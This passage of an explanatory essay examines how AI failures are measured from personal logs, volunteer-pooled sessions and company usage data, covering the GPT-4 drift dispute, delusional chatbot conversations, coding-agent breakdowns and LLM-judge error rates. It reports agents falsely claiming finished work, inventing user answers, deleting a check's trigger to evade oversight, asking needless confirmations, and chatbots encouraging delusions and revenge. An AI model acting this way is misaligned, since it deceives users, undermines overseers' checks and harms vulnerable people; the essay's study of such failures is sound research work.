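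But bad performance and a false identity did not always go together. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical exam through Google's official service and about 37% through each of three resellers. The fingerprint still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, although one match was fairly loose. Something else in the resellers' systems may have caused the drop. Another endpoint, sold as GPT-4o mini, had a fingerprint that matched a small Qwen model. When tested directly, that Qwen model scored 42.93% on a set of hard science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.61%, but only 3.33% on competition mathematics, where GPT-4o mini scored 14.44%. A power user who judged identity by the quality of the answers could have been wrong in both cases.

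### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Even when researchers know which two versions they are comparing, they can misread the difference. In 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. In one test, GPT-4 was told to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. The June version did far worse, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had lost ability.

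Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers, which have factors other than 1 and themselves, and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". That switch looks like a collapse in performance on a test made up only of primes, but would have looked like a huge improvement on one made up only of composites.

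Chen and colleagues later published a version with 500 primes and 500 composites, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Their breakdown of the June answers implies that the model was right on about 2% of the primes and nearly 100% of the composites, so its overall score depended almost entirely on the share of primes in the test.

The 84.0% also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor went too far in calling all the versions "equally awful". They excluded composites with any factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in their range, including even numbers and multiples of five. The March version could evidently recognise many of these easier composites.

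Much of the difference came from whether the model wrote out its working. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6%. The June version did not follow the instruction, and scored about 51% with or without it. Its average reply was 3.9 characters long, down from 638.3 in March. This is clear evidence that the model's behaviour changed. To show that it had lost the ability, someone would have needed to find a prompt that made it write out the steps and then check whether it still failed.

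The code test had a similar problem. It measured whether the output would run exactly as written, so correct code with a line of explanation could fail. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the researchers did not check whether the code itself was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded in a later talk that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. Such a change could still stop someone's software from working. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes a statement from OpenAI acknowledging that performance might have declined on some tasks. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse overall and thought the lack of release notes might matter more.

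A power user in the same position can safely report that a prompt which used to work has stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor could investigate the dispute because both versions were still available for them to test with their own numbers. Someone who has only an old log can't do that once the model has been withdrawn.

### Asking the model

Asking the model what went wrong is an unreliable substitute for this work because, as with confessions under pressure, the answer may reflect the question more than the cause. The model also cannot directly observe most of the layers in the table. It can quote an error message in its context, but it normally receives no information about which server is running it or what the harness has removed.

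Models are unreliable even about their own identity. When Cai and colleagues asked open models about details such as their size or whether they were quantised, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. Adding a one-line system prompt that identified a model as Llama often made it give the wrong name.

Researchers have had some success in getting models to report habits learned in training. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, gave seven copies of an open model one hidden behaviour each, such as replying in French whenever a prompt contained a certain code word. An eighth copy had none. The models mostly did not report these behaviours when asked general questions about themselves. The researchers then trained a small add-on for each model, using its internal activity and its training data, to help it describe what it had learned.

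They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. The add-on succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for an earlier method. But 29% of its individual answers confidently described a wrong behaviour, as did 59% of the earlier method's. For the model that switched to French, the earlier method never found the right behaviour, and at least 99% of its answers described a wrong one.

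There is some evidence that the reports reflect more than the training data. The researchers tested the French-switching model at several points during its training. The add-on succeeded on at most 8% of questions before the model had properly learned the behaviour, and on more than 50% afterwards.

This is useful for a company checking its own model, but it requires the weights and the training data, which the user of a commercial coding agent doesn't have. An ordinary explanation from the model is best treated as a suggestion to test. The user can test an explanation that involves a rule in the system prompt by removing the rule and rerunning the task, but has no way to check one that involves high server load.

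### Narrowing down the cause

A user who suspects that the model has changed can rule out some of the other layers:

1. Save the starting code, the prompts, the rules file and any saved memory. Record the exact model version, the harness version, the reasoning effort and the temperature, if the harness reveals them.
2. Rerun the task many times without changing anything. If a task fails about half of the time, two batches of 20 runs can easily differ by 30 percentage points through chance alone. With 100 runs in each batch, the margin is about 14 points.
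3. Change one layer at a time. Try an older harness version with the same model, then a different effort level, then a fresh session in place of a long one. If another company hosts the same model, run the task there too. If the older model is still available, run it with everything else the same.
4. Keep a small set of tasks with known answers and run it regularly, starting before anything seems wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a fixed set of this kind for researchers who use models to label data, and advises rerunning it whenever the provider, the model version or the settings change.

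If the failure rate changes with the harness version, the harness is probably responsible. If it changes with the hosting company, the servers are the more likely cause, although two hosts may also use different settings or system prompts. If it changes only when the user switches between two dated versions of the model, the model is the most likely cause.

Some facts can come only from the provider:

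- which model and which type of server handled each request
- whether the model was quantised, and what sampling settings the server used
- exactly what text reached the model, including any instructions added on the server
- when the company changed any of these, and what share of requests each change affected.

The provider's engineers have the best chance of looking these up if a complaint includes exact times and any request identifiers in the log. In August 2025, even a user who had done everything on the list would have had to wait until September for Anthropic to publish the dates of the bugs.

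## Logs pooled from volunteers

A user who reruns a task learns what happens with their own prompts and projects, but not whether other people have the same trouble. To find that out, researchers have pooled logs that many users donated or agreed to share. Pooled logs can still be misleading, because volunteers differ from other users and researchers must decide what counts as a failure in conversations they took no part in.

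### Nineteen users with delusional conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a call for volunteers, some came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists referred others. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

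A sample chosen this way can show what delusional conversations with chatbots are like, but not how often chatbots feed delusions, since every log in it contains some. An LLM judge checked the messages for 28 behaviours and found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. In one log, a user wrote about killing people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge.

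The pool is also very uneven. One participant supplied 31% of the messages and two supplied 48%, while five submitted a single conversation each. A percentage of all messages therefore mostly describes a few people. The researchers partly corrected for this by also calculating averages that weighted participants equally. By that measure, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same messages to ask whether the user or the chatbot led. They modelled the chance that each message would endorse a delusion:

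log-odds of a delusional message = speaker's baseline + influence of the speaker's own earlier messages + influence of the other party's earlier messages

In the model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. The researchers estimated how strong the effect was and how many of the affected speaker's turns it took to fade by half.

| Direction of influence | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Average influence over the logs |
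|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had by far the strongest immediate effect, but it faded quickly, and after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, at 1.09, which roughly triples the odds that its next message will endorse a delusion. In this model, users mostly set off the sudden rises in delusional talk and chatbots kept it going. A version in which the chatbot had no effect on the user fitted the data much worse.

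The order of the messages doesn't prove that one caused the other. Suppose a user becomes increasingly convinced of a theory because of sleepless nights or something they read elsewhere. Delusional messages from the user would then keep following delusional messages from the chatbot, even if the chatbot's replies made no difference. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden cause like this could produce the pattern.

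Some of the apparent influence could also come from the labelling. Each time the judge labelled a message, its input included the three preceding messages, so a delusional passage may have made it more likely to label the next message delusional too. The researchers treated the labels as error-free.

Mehta and colleagues rule out an experiment on users as unethical. But researchers could test how the chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones without putting anyone at risk. They could take a recorded conversation, replace some of the chatbot's earlier replies and generate the next one, much as Li and colleagues did with ordinary conversations.

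### Seven colleagues at one organisation

In February 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. METR wanted to know how much time the tool had saved them in January. An LLM judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful work without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent.

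The judge counted work as failed if the user explicitly disapproved of it, and generally as successful if the user moved on without complaint. On this basis, the staff had worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits, partly because people use an agent for tasks they expect it to do well. Some of the work would also not have happened without AI, including 3.5 of the eight code contributions checked from one person.

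The range matters more than the exact figures. These seven people had the same employer and used the same tool in the same month, yet the highest estimate was almost nine times the lowest. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. A report from any one of the seven would have been a poor guide to the other six.

### Failures that developers complained about

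The collections of coding sessions are much larger. Tang and colleagues drew their 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Most came from developers who had exported their chats with a tool called SpecStory and published them with their code. The other 5,785 came from an early version of *SWE-chat*, whose volunteers install a program that logs their sessions publicly.

Tang and colleagues counted only breakdowns that a developer corrected or objected to. The most common kind was breaking an explicit rule (38.33%), followed by misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) and the inaccurate self-reports mentioned earlier (22.58%), with some overlap. In one inaccurate report, an agent asked to fully check that a feature was complete replied that all ten tasks were in place. The developer immediately hit a database error because a column was missing.

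Most of the harm was minor. In 90.5% of breakdowns the only harm was extra effort or lost trust, and only 11 breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse. The study is less informative about causes. The judge could not determine a cause in 26.85% of cases, and the most common cause it identified, the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction (36.49%), describes the failure more than it explains it.

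Breakdowns also tended to occur in consecutive sessions. The chance that a session contained a breakdown was 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository had one, and 0.336 if it did not. One breakdown might cause another, for instance because the agent leaves behind faulty code, but differences between projects could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose that half of all repositories have breakdowns in 60% of their sessions and the other half in 20%, and that no session affects the next. The chance of a breakdown would then be 0.50 after a session with one and 0.33 after a session without, because a session with a breakdown is more likely to come from a repository where they are frequent.

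Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing sessions within the same repository. Whichever explanation is right, a thousand sessions from one project are weaker evidence than a thousand from different projects.

SWE-chat grew from 6,000 sessions in its first release to almost 18,000 by September 2026, drawn from more than 700 repositories. Tang and colleagues report that 44% of the code agents wrote in the first release ended up in the code developers saved to their projects. In the later version, the figure is 59.4%. Agents may have improved, but the later version also covers more people and projects, so the two figures alone don't show how much.

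How well agents appear to work in the collection also depends on the measure. Users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts in the Claude Code sessions, yet an LLM judge gave 87.5% of all sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Both figures can be accurate because a developer may correct an agent several times and still end up with what they wanted.

The average success score was 73.2, but this covers only the sessions that the program captured. The researchers calculated how the average would change if some abandoned sessions had not been captured and all of them deserved zero. If such sessions made up 10% of the total, the average would fall to 65.9, and if they made up 30%, to 51.2.

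### Failures that users did not mention

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count the failures that a study of complaints misses. They used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations.

Finding a failure that the user didn't complain about requires some other sign that something went wrong, so three models first tagged each turn with any of 63 signals. Some signals concerned the AI, such as drifting off topic or making an unstated assumption, and others concerned the user, such as expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of the tags, without the conversation itself, and judged whether the conversation had failed and, if so, whether the user had openly indicated a problem.

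By this method, 63% of the conversations contained a failure. Of those failures, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. In the three most common kinds of invisible failure, the user left abruptly, the model gave a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant, or the model gave a wrong answer with complete confidence.

The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user wrote only one message, so no objection to the reply could appear in the log. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Leaving is also ambiguous, because a user may stop typing at the same point whether they got a good answer or gave up.

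The WildChat replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the design almost guaranteed that, because no user could react to the new replies. The fall in the failure rate is better evidence, although Opus 4.6 was both a tested model and the judge, so it could have overlooked its own mistakes.

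Visible failures were especially common in software development, where users can often tell that something is broken. That fits the earlier point that expert users report more failures than novices who see the same output. Complaints collected from programmers may therefore miss fewer failures than complaints from people asking about history or health.

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, also looked for failures without relying on complaints. Their study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), was inspired by Greenblatt's essay and covered 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. They looked for overselling, where the agent's account would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than it was. They also looked for monitor evasion, where the agent weakened a check on its work without permission.

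The judge compared each claim the agent made with the tool output and any reasoning in the log. In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 blank answers. The agent invented a choice for each, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user asked where the answers had come from, but even without that question, the log would have shown that the tool had returned blanks.

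Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. These rates are far lower than others from similar sessions, mainly because Transluce used a much stricter definition.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | Any interruption, correction, rejection or failure report by the user | 50.2% of prompts in Claude Code sessions |
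| Tang and colleagues | Breakdowns that the user objected to and that passed a second check | About 5 per 100 user messages in command-line sessions |
| *SWE-chat* | Sessions that a judge scored below 50 out of 100 | 12.5% of sessions |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |

People could quote the first row to attack coding agents or the last row to defend them. A power user who compares their failure rate with a published one has to apply the same definition of failure to their own log.

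### Mistakes by LLM judges

All of these studies used LLM judges, because nobody could read so many conversations. The judges made mistakes in both directions. METR's judge tended to count a task as successful if the user quit without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it missed cases where the user started a new session to retry a task that had failed earlier.

Tang and colleagues first used a model to extract 29,896 breakdowns, but a second pass found that the evidence supported only 53.9% of them. About 42% of the rejected records concerned agent behaviour that the developer had not objected to. The other 58% depended on something the log did not show, most often a supposed failure to do a task that the agent could have done outside the recorded chat.

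Power users who ask a model to search their logs for failures could easily have the same problem. A single pass could produce a long, convincing list in which almost half the entries lack support.

The second pass also depended on its instructions. When the researchers removed the descriptions of common errors from its prompt, it kept 74.0% of the records in a test instead of 56.2%. They read 30 of the extra records, and 27 were wrong. With the full prompt, two experts judged 93% of a sample of the surviving records to be genuine. The judge that labelled those records matched the experts' agreed answer 84% of the time on the type of failure, 72% on the cause and 64% on the severity of the damage. The experts also often disagreed with each other about cause and severity, so a better model might not help much.

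False positives are a particular problem when a behaviour is rare. Moore and colleagues had people check the judge's labels on ten random messages for each of the 28 behaviours. The judge flagged the behaviour in 49 of the 280 cases, while the human majority found it in 25. The judge flagged 19 of those 25 cases and 30 of the other 255 (about 12%).

If a judge with those error rates looked for something that occurs in 1% of messages, it would flag about 12.4% of all messages, and only about one flag in sixteen would be correct. Moore and colleagues knew of this danger and set a stricter threshold for the most serious behaviours. They also read every message the judge flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and found that 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts were correct, but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

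For the same reason, Transluce's 1.8% figure is reliable only if the judge wrongly flagged far fewer than 1.8% of the sessions. The researchers tried to keep such errors rare. They had a second model argue against every severe finding, then reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed and revised the instructions.

Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than it looks. In the WildChat study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels when both read the same summary of tags, but on 86% when they read the conversations instead. Errors in the tags could have led both models to make the same mistake.

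### Incidents posted on X

Researchers can also collect failures that users have already published. For *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and command-line sessions that people had posted on X. They counted 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, defining scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals.

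Dividing 698 by the number of transcripts gives about 0.4%, but people mostly post unusual sessions, so this is not a failure rate for AI systems. The collection is more useful as a list of cases to investigate. A post that includes enough of the transcript can support the claim that a behaviour occurs, although a screenshot may leave out the earlier prompts that caused it.

The number of incidents in the last month was 4.9 times that in the first. That growth is hard to interpret because the count depends on several things at once:

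incidents found = sessions × share with the behaviour × share of those that users notice × share of those that users post × share of those posts that researchers find

Suppose that, over those months, the number of sessions doubled and users became 50% more likely to post an incident. Those two changes alone would triple the count, and the behaviour would need to become only 63% more common to account for the rest of the growth. If sessions had tripled instead, a 63% rise in posting would explain all of the growth with no change in the models. Publicity can increase posting, because people who have read about a type of misbehaviour are more likely to recognise it and to think it worth sharing.

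The growth could still be real, because agents were taking on longer tasks with less supervision, which gives them more opportunities to misbehave. To find out, researchers would need the number of sessions each month and a sample of sessions from people who had not posted anything.

### Greenblatt's failures in the pooled logs

Several of Greenblatt's complaints recur in the pooled coding sessions. The clearest is that agents made false or inflated claims of success, which Tang and colleagues found through developers' objections and Transluce found by checking the claims against the record. Agents also often ignored explicit instructions, as Greenblatt's did when he told them not to stop early. Some of the monitor evasion that Transluce describes resembles the session in which a model output the required sentence without completing the checklist. In one case, after a script stopped an agent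 from making changes it was supposed to delegate, the agent deleted the script's trigger.

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay had complained that Opus 4.6 dismissed newly failing tests as "pre-existing" without checking. Transluce also saw agents skip tests, often claiming that the errors were old or unrelated, and seldom checking. But the researchers usually couldn't tell from the log whether the agent was right.

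These patterns therefore also occur outside Greenblatt's set-up, which addresses one of the main doubts about his account. The two studies are not fully independent, though, because both include sessions from SWE-chat.

Other parts of Greenblatt's account are much harder to check, such as his claim that models quietly skipped the difficult parts of a task. Transluce decided not to measure laziness because neglect is hard to prove from a transcript, and it found lies of omission harder to detect than false statements. The transcripts also lack the full codebase, so the researchers often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. Greenblatt could inspect the results himself and knew what he had wanted.

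The pooled studies also can't confirm his estimate that Opus 4.6 cheated "well over 50%" of the time on some very hard tasks. Testing it would require picking out sessions with such tasks and having experts check the work. The studies don't settle whether Opus 4.6 behaved better or worse than Opus 4.5 either. The SpecStory exports do not record the model, and Transluce warns against comparing models in its data because people used them for different tasks.

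Greenblatt noticed that agents tended to stop early as the context window filled up. Researchers might be able to test this with SWE-chat, which records how many tokens each session used, by checking whether unfinished work becomes more common near the limit.

Volunteering affects each pool differently. The 19 chatbot users or their families came forward because something had gone badly wrong, so harm is far more common among them than among other users. The developers in the coding studies had agreed to publish their sessions, so they were mostly early adopters with public projects. Confidential company work is largely missing, which could raise or lower the failure rate. People who gave up on agents are also missing, as they are from power users' logs, which probably lowers it.

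Pooled logs can also depend heavily on one person. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion that Transluce found, possibly because that user had written explicit rules for reviewing code. An agent can evade review only where review is required, so developers with strict rules will record more evasion than those with none. If the one user supplied only a small share of the sessions, the rate for everyone else would be closer to 1% than to 1.9%.

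## Usage data held by AI companies

Volunteer pools leave out most AI users. The companies that run the models have records of nearly everyone, including users who never complain or publish anything. They also know how many conversations took place, so they can calculate failure rates that neither a power user nor a volunteer project could. But nobody can read millions of conversations, and many users would object if company staff tried, so the published rates depend on automated labels, which outsiders usually can't check.

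### How Clio turns conversations into counts

A company usually starts with a random sample of conversations. A language model labels or summarises each one, leaving out private details, and the analysts see only counts and descriptions of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. Clio records attributes of each conversation, called facets. It counts some directly, such as the number of turns. A model writes others, such as a short description of the topic, and has instructions to omit anything private.
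2. Clio converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the conversations into clusters.
3. A model looks at sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
4. Clio discards clusters that have too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then reads the remaining summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
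5. Clio arranges thousands of narrow clusters under a few dozen broad ones and displays them on a map. Analysts can colour the map by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test it, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but much weaker evidence that a model can tell a true report of finished work from a false one.

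The minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it also removes unusual users from the results. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of system, gives 50 chats as an example minimum. A power user with a rare project could have hundreds of failed sessions and still be missing, because the cluster would contain only one account. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviours and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum and allows a few authorised staff to trace results to accounts, so the company can learn more than it publishes.

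Anthropic has since described a similar system, Anthropic Insights, that can also tally answers to fixed questions, such as how many times Claude corrected itself in a conversation. These tallies are more useful than topic clusters for estimating how often a model fails.

### Finding failures through users' reactions

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for failures that fixed questions miss because nobody has thought to ask about them. LLM judges search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for places where the user's mood gets worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, and quote the evidence. Finally, they group the cases to find common patterns.

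In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT supplied code that deleted whole rows without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and reported back that all their data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work on something in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A third user got almost the same follow-up question at the end of eight replies in a row, though any one of those replies would have seemed harmless by itself.

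The judges can also misclassify a reaction. They flagged one conversation for emotional distress because it contained increasingly desperate pleas for money. The user was asking ChatGPT to rewrite those pleas to send to someone else, possibly as part of a scam. The conversation did contain a real problem, but Sheahan calls its discovery "a fortunate catch".

Sheahan checked the method against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation. They are a sensible place to look for violations, but a worsening mood is weak evidence by itself. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, only about 2% of these would.

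The judges also detected known differences between models without being told what to expect. For example, they rated GPT-5 as less warm than GPT-4o and less likely to make untrue statements. This is reassuring, but it does not test whether the judges can detect failures that nobody knew about. In a separate test against labels from human experts, newer judges were better than older ones at finding real problems without raising false alarms.

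The article gives no failure rates. Its examples support existence claims, and they give OpenAI's researchers something to investigate further.

### Three studies that give rates

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs or takes over their moral judgements or personal decisions. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

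The most common severe problem was reality distortion, which includes confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The earlier study of 19 people with delusional conversations could not provide such a rate. But the two studies cover different chatbots and use different definitions, so the 0.076% does not measure how common those 19 people's experiences are.

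Most of these ratings concern a risk of harm, since a single transcript rarely shows what the user did next. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably an underestimate, because someone who regrets acting on Claude's advice may never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A search that starts from worsening moods, like OpenAI's, would probably miss many of them. The share of such conversations in the ratings data appeared to rise during 2025, particularly after May. The researchers are unsure why, partly because the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed. Provider data can therefore have selection effects too.

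Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step. A power user may therefore start interrupting more often even if the model stays the same. Vanik's interruptions per tool call rose more than sixfold within weeks, so growing experience is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

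The study also covers 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API. Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% as having a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes mistakenly detected a human. The researchers could not link the API calls into sessions or read the underlying data. They also could not reliably tell real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest clusters appeared to be security evaluations.

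OpenAI has published rates that come closer to Greenblatt's complaints. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. An LLM judge checked the final reply in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some of the rates per 100,000 replies were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
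|---|---|---|
| Claims to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Misstates or invents results from tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |

In about 1 of every 390 replies, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished. The rate per conversation would be higher. If every reply carried the same independent risk, a ten-reply conversation would have about a 2.6% chance of containing at least one false claim.

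Even so, this is far below what Greenblatt described. One reason may be that the sample excludes Codex, the API, business accounts and conversations with attached files, where power users do much of their hardest work. Many ordinary ChatGPT replies also involve no task that the model could leave half done.

The third row of the table depends on the model's full reasoning text, which OpenAI can read but its customers can't. A company could therefore look for evidence of whether the agent had any sign that the festival page was broken when it called the page finished, which Meiklejohn's log could not show. Williams and colleagues warn that such evidence may become harder to find if future models leave key steps out of their reasoning or learn to hide their intentions.

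Williams and colleagues also used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex. These employees probably resemble power users more than typical ChatGPT users do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories in tests based on such sessions.

### Why most flags can be wrong when a behaviour is rare

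Suppose that a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. An LLM judge catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. In a sample of a million, the expected results are:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the behaviour | 100 | 90 |
| Without it | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9%) are correct. A company that used the share of conversations flagged as the behaviour's rate would report about 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

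In principle, the company could correct for the judge's errors:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

With the exact error rates, the formula gives the correct answer of 0.01%. But if the company had estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give 0.12%, and at 1.1% the result would be negative. People would have to check about a million conversations without the behaviour to reduce the typical error in the estimated false-alarm rate to 0.01 percentage points.

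If half of the conversations in a test contain the behaviour, 99% of the same judge's flags will be correct. The test set Sheahan used also contained a larger share of problems than real traffic does. That is reasonable for comparing judges, but the share of correct flags would be lower in ordinary use.

A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were fully independent, it would confirm 81 of the real cases and about 100 of the false ones, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, two models often make the same mistake on the same conversation.

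User reports can help more, because a company can use them to find the conversations where its tools work best, even if the reports are poor evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is present in one in ten of the conversations that users send in with a complaint, the original judge would be right about 91% of its flags.

In the disempowerment study, the judge labelled only 0.076% of conversations as severe reality distortion, so its false-alarm rate for that label can't have been much above 0.076%, far below the 1% in the example. But a false-alarm rate of 0.038% would mean that half of the flags were wrong. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the judge's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. A moderate case that the judge called severe would count as a match by that standard, so the true rate of severe cases could differ noticeably from 0.076%.

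Even a random sample of a million conversations will probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### What an average can hide

A low overall failure rate can be correct even if the model fails often for a few users. Suppose 10,000 people have 100 conversations each, and the model fails in 1,000 of the million conversations. The overall failure rate is 0.1%. If all the failures happen to 100 of those people, their failure rate is 10% and everyone else's is zero. Those 100 people could be the power users who are complaining, and their complaints would be consistent with the company's 0.1% figure.

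There is a limit to how bad things can be for any group:

group's failure rate ≤ overall failure rate ÷ group's share of all conversations

In the example, the 100 people have 1% of the conversations, so their rate can be as high as 0.1% ÷ 0.01 = 10%. But power users have more conversations than other people. If these 100 people had 20% of all conversations, and the overall rate were still 0.1%, their rate could be at most 0.5%. A company could therefore make its averages much more informative by also publishing the share of conversations from its heaviest users.

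An average rate of sycophancy can hide much higher rates for some users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a random sample of a million conversations were requests for personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes the study's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Sycophantic guidance therefore made up only about 0.5% of all conversations, but someone who uses Claude mainly to talk about a relationship could reasonably expect it in one conversation out of four.

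Sharma and colleagues found a similar spread. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

These studies break their results down by topic, which helps only if failures depend on the topic. Finding out whether failures are concentrated among a few people requires many sessions from each person, which even a huge sample of sessions usually doesn't provide. One Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each. Anthropic could instead choose a few thousand users at random and analyse everything they did for a month.

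Heavy use can also change while the median stays the same. According to Anthropic, the median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds throughout the months it studied, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic warns that its reassuring averages can obscure the most autonomous and risky uses.

### What the company can see and what others can check

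A company knows when it changed the model, the system prompt or the servers, and can compare thousands of users before and after each change. Anthropic could calculate reads per edit for a large sample of Claude Code users in the weeks around 9 February 2026, separately for each model and effort setting. That would answer several questions that Vanik's logs did not, including whether the drop in his figures was limited to his projects.

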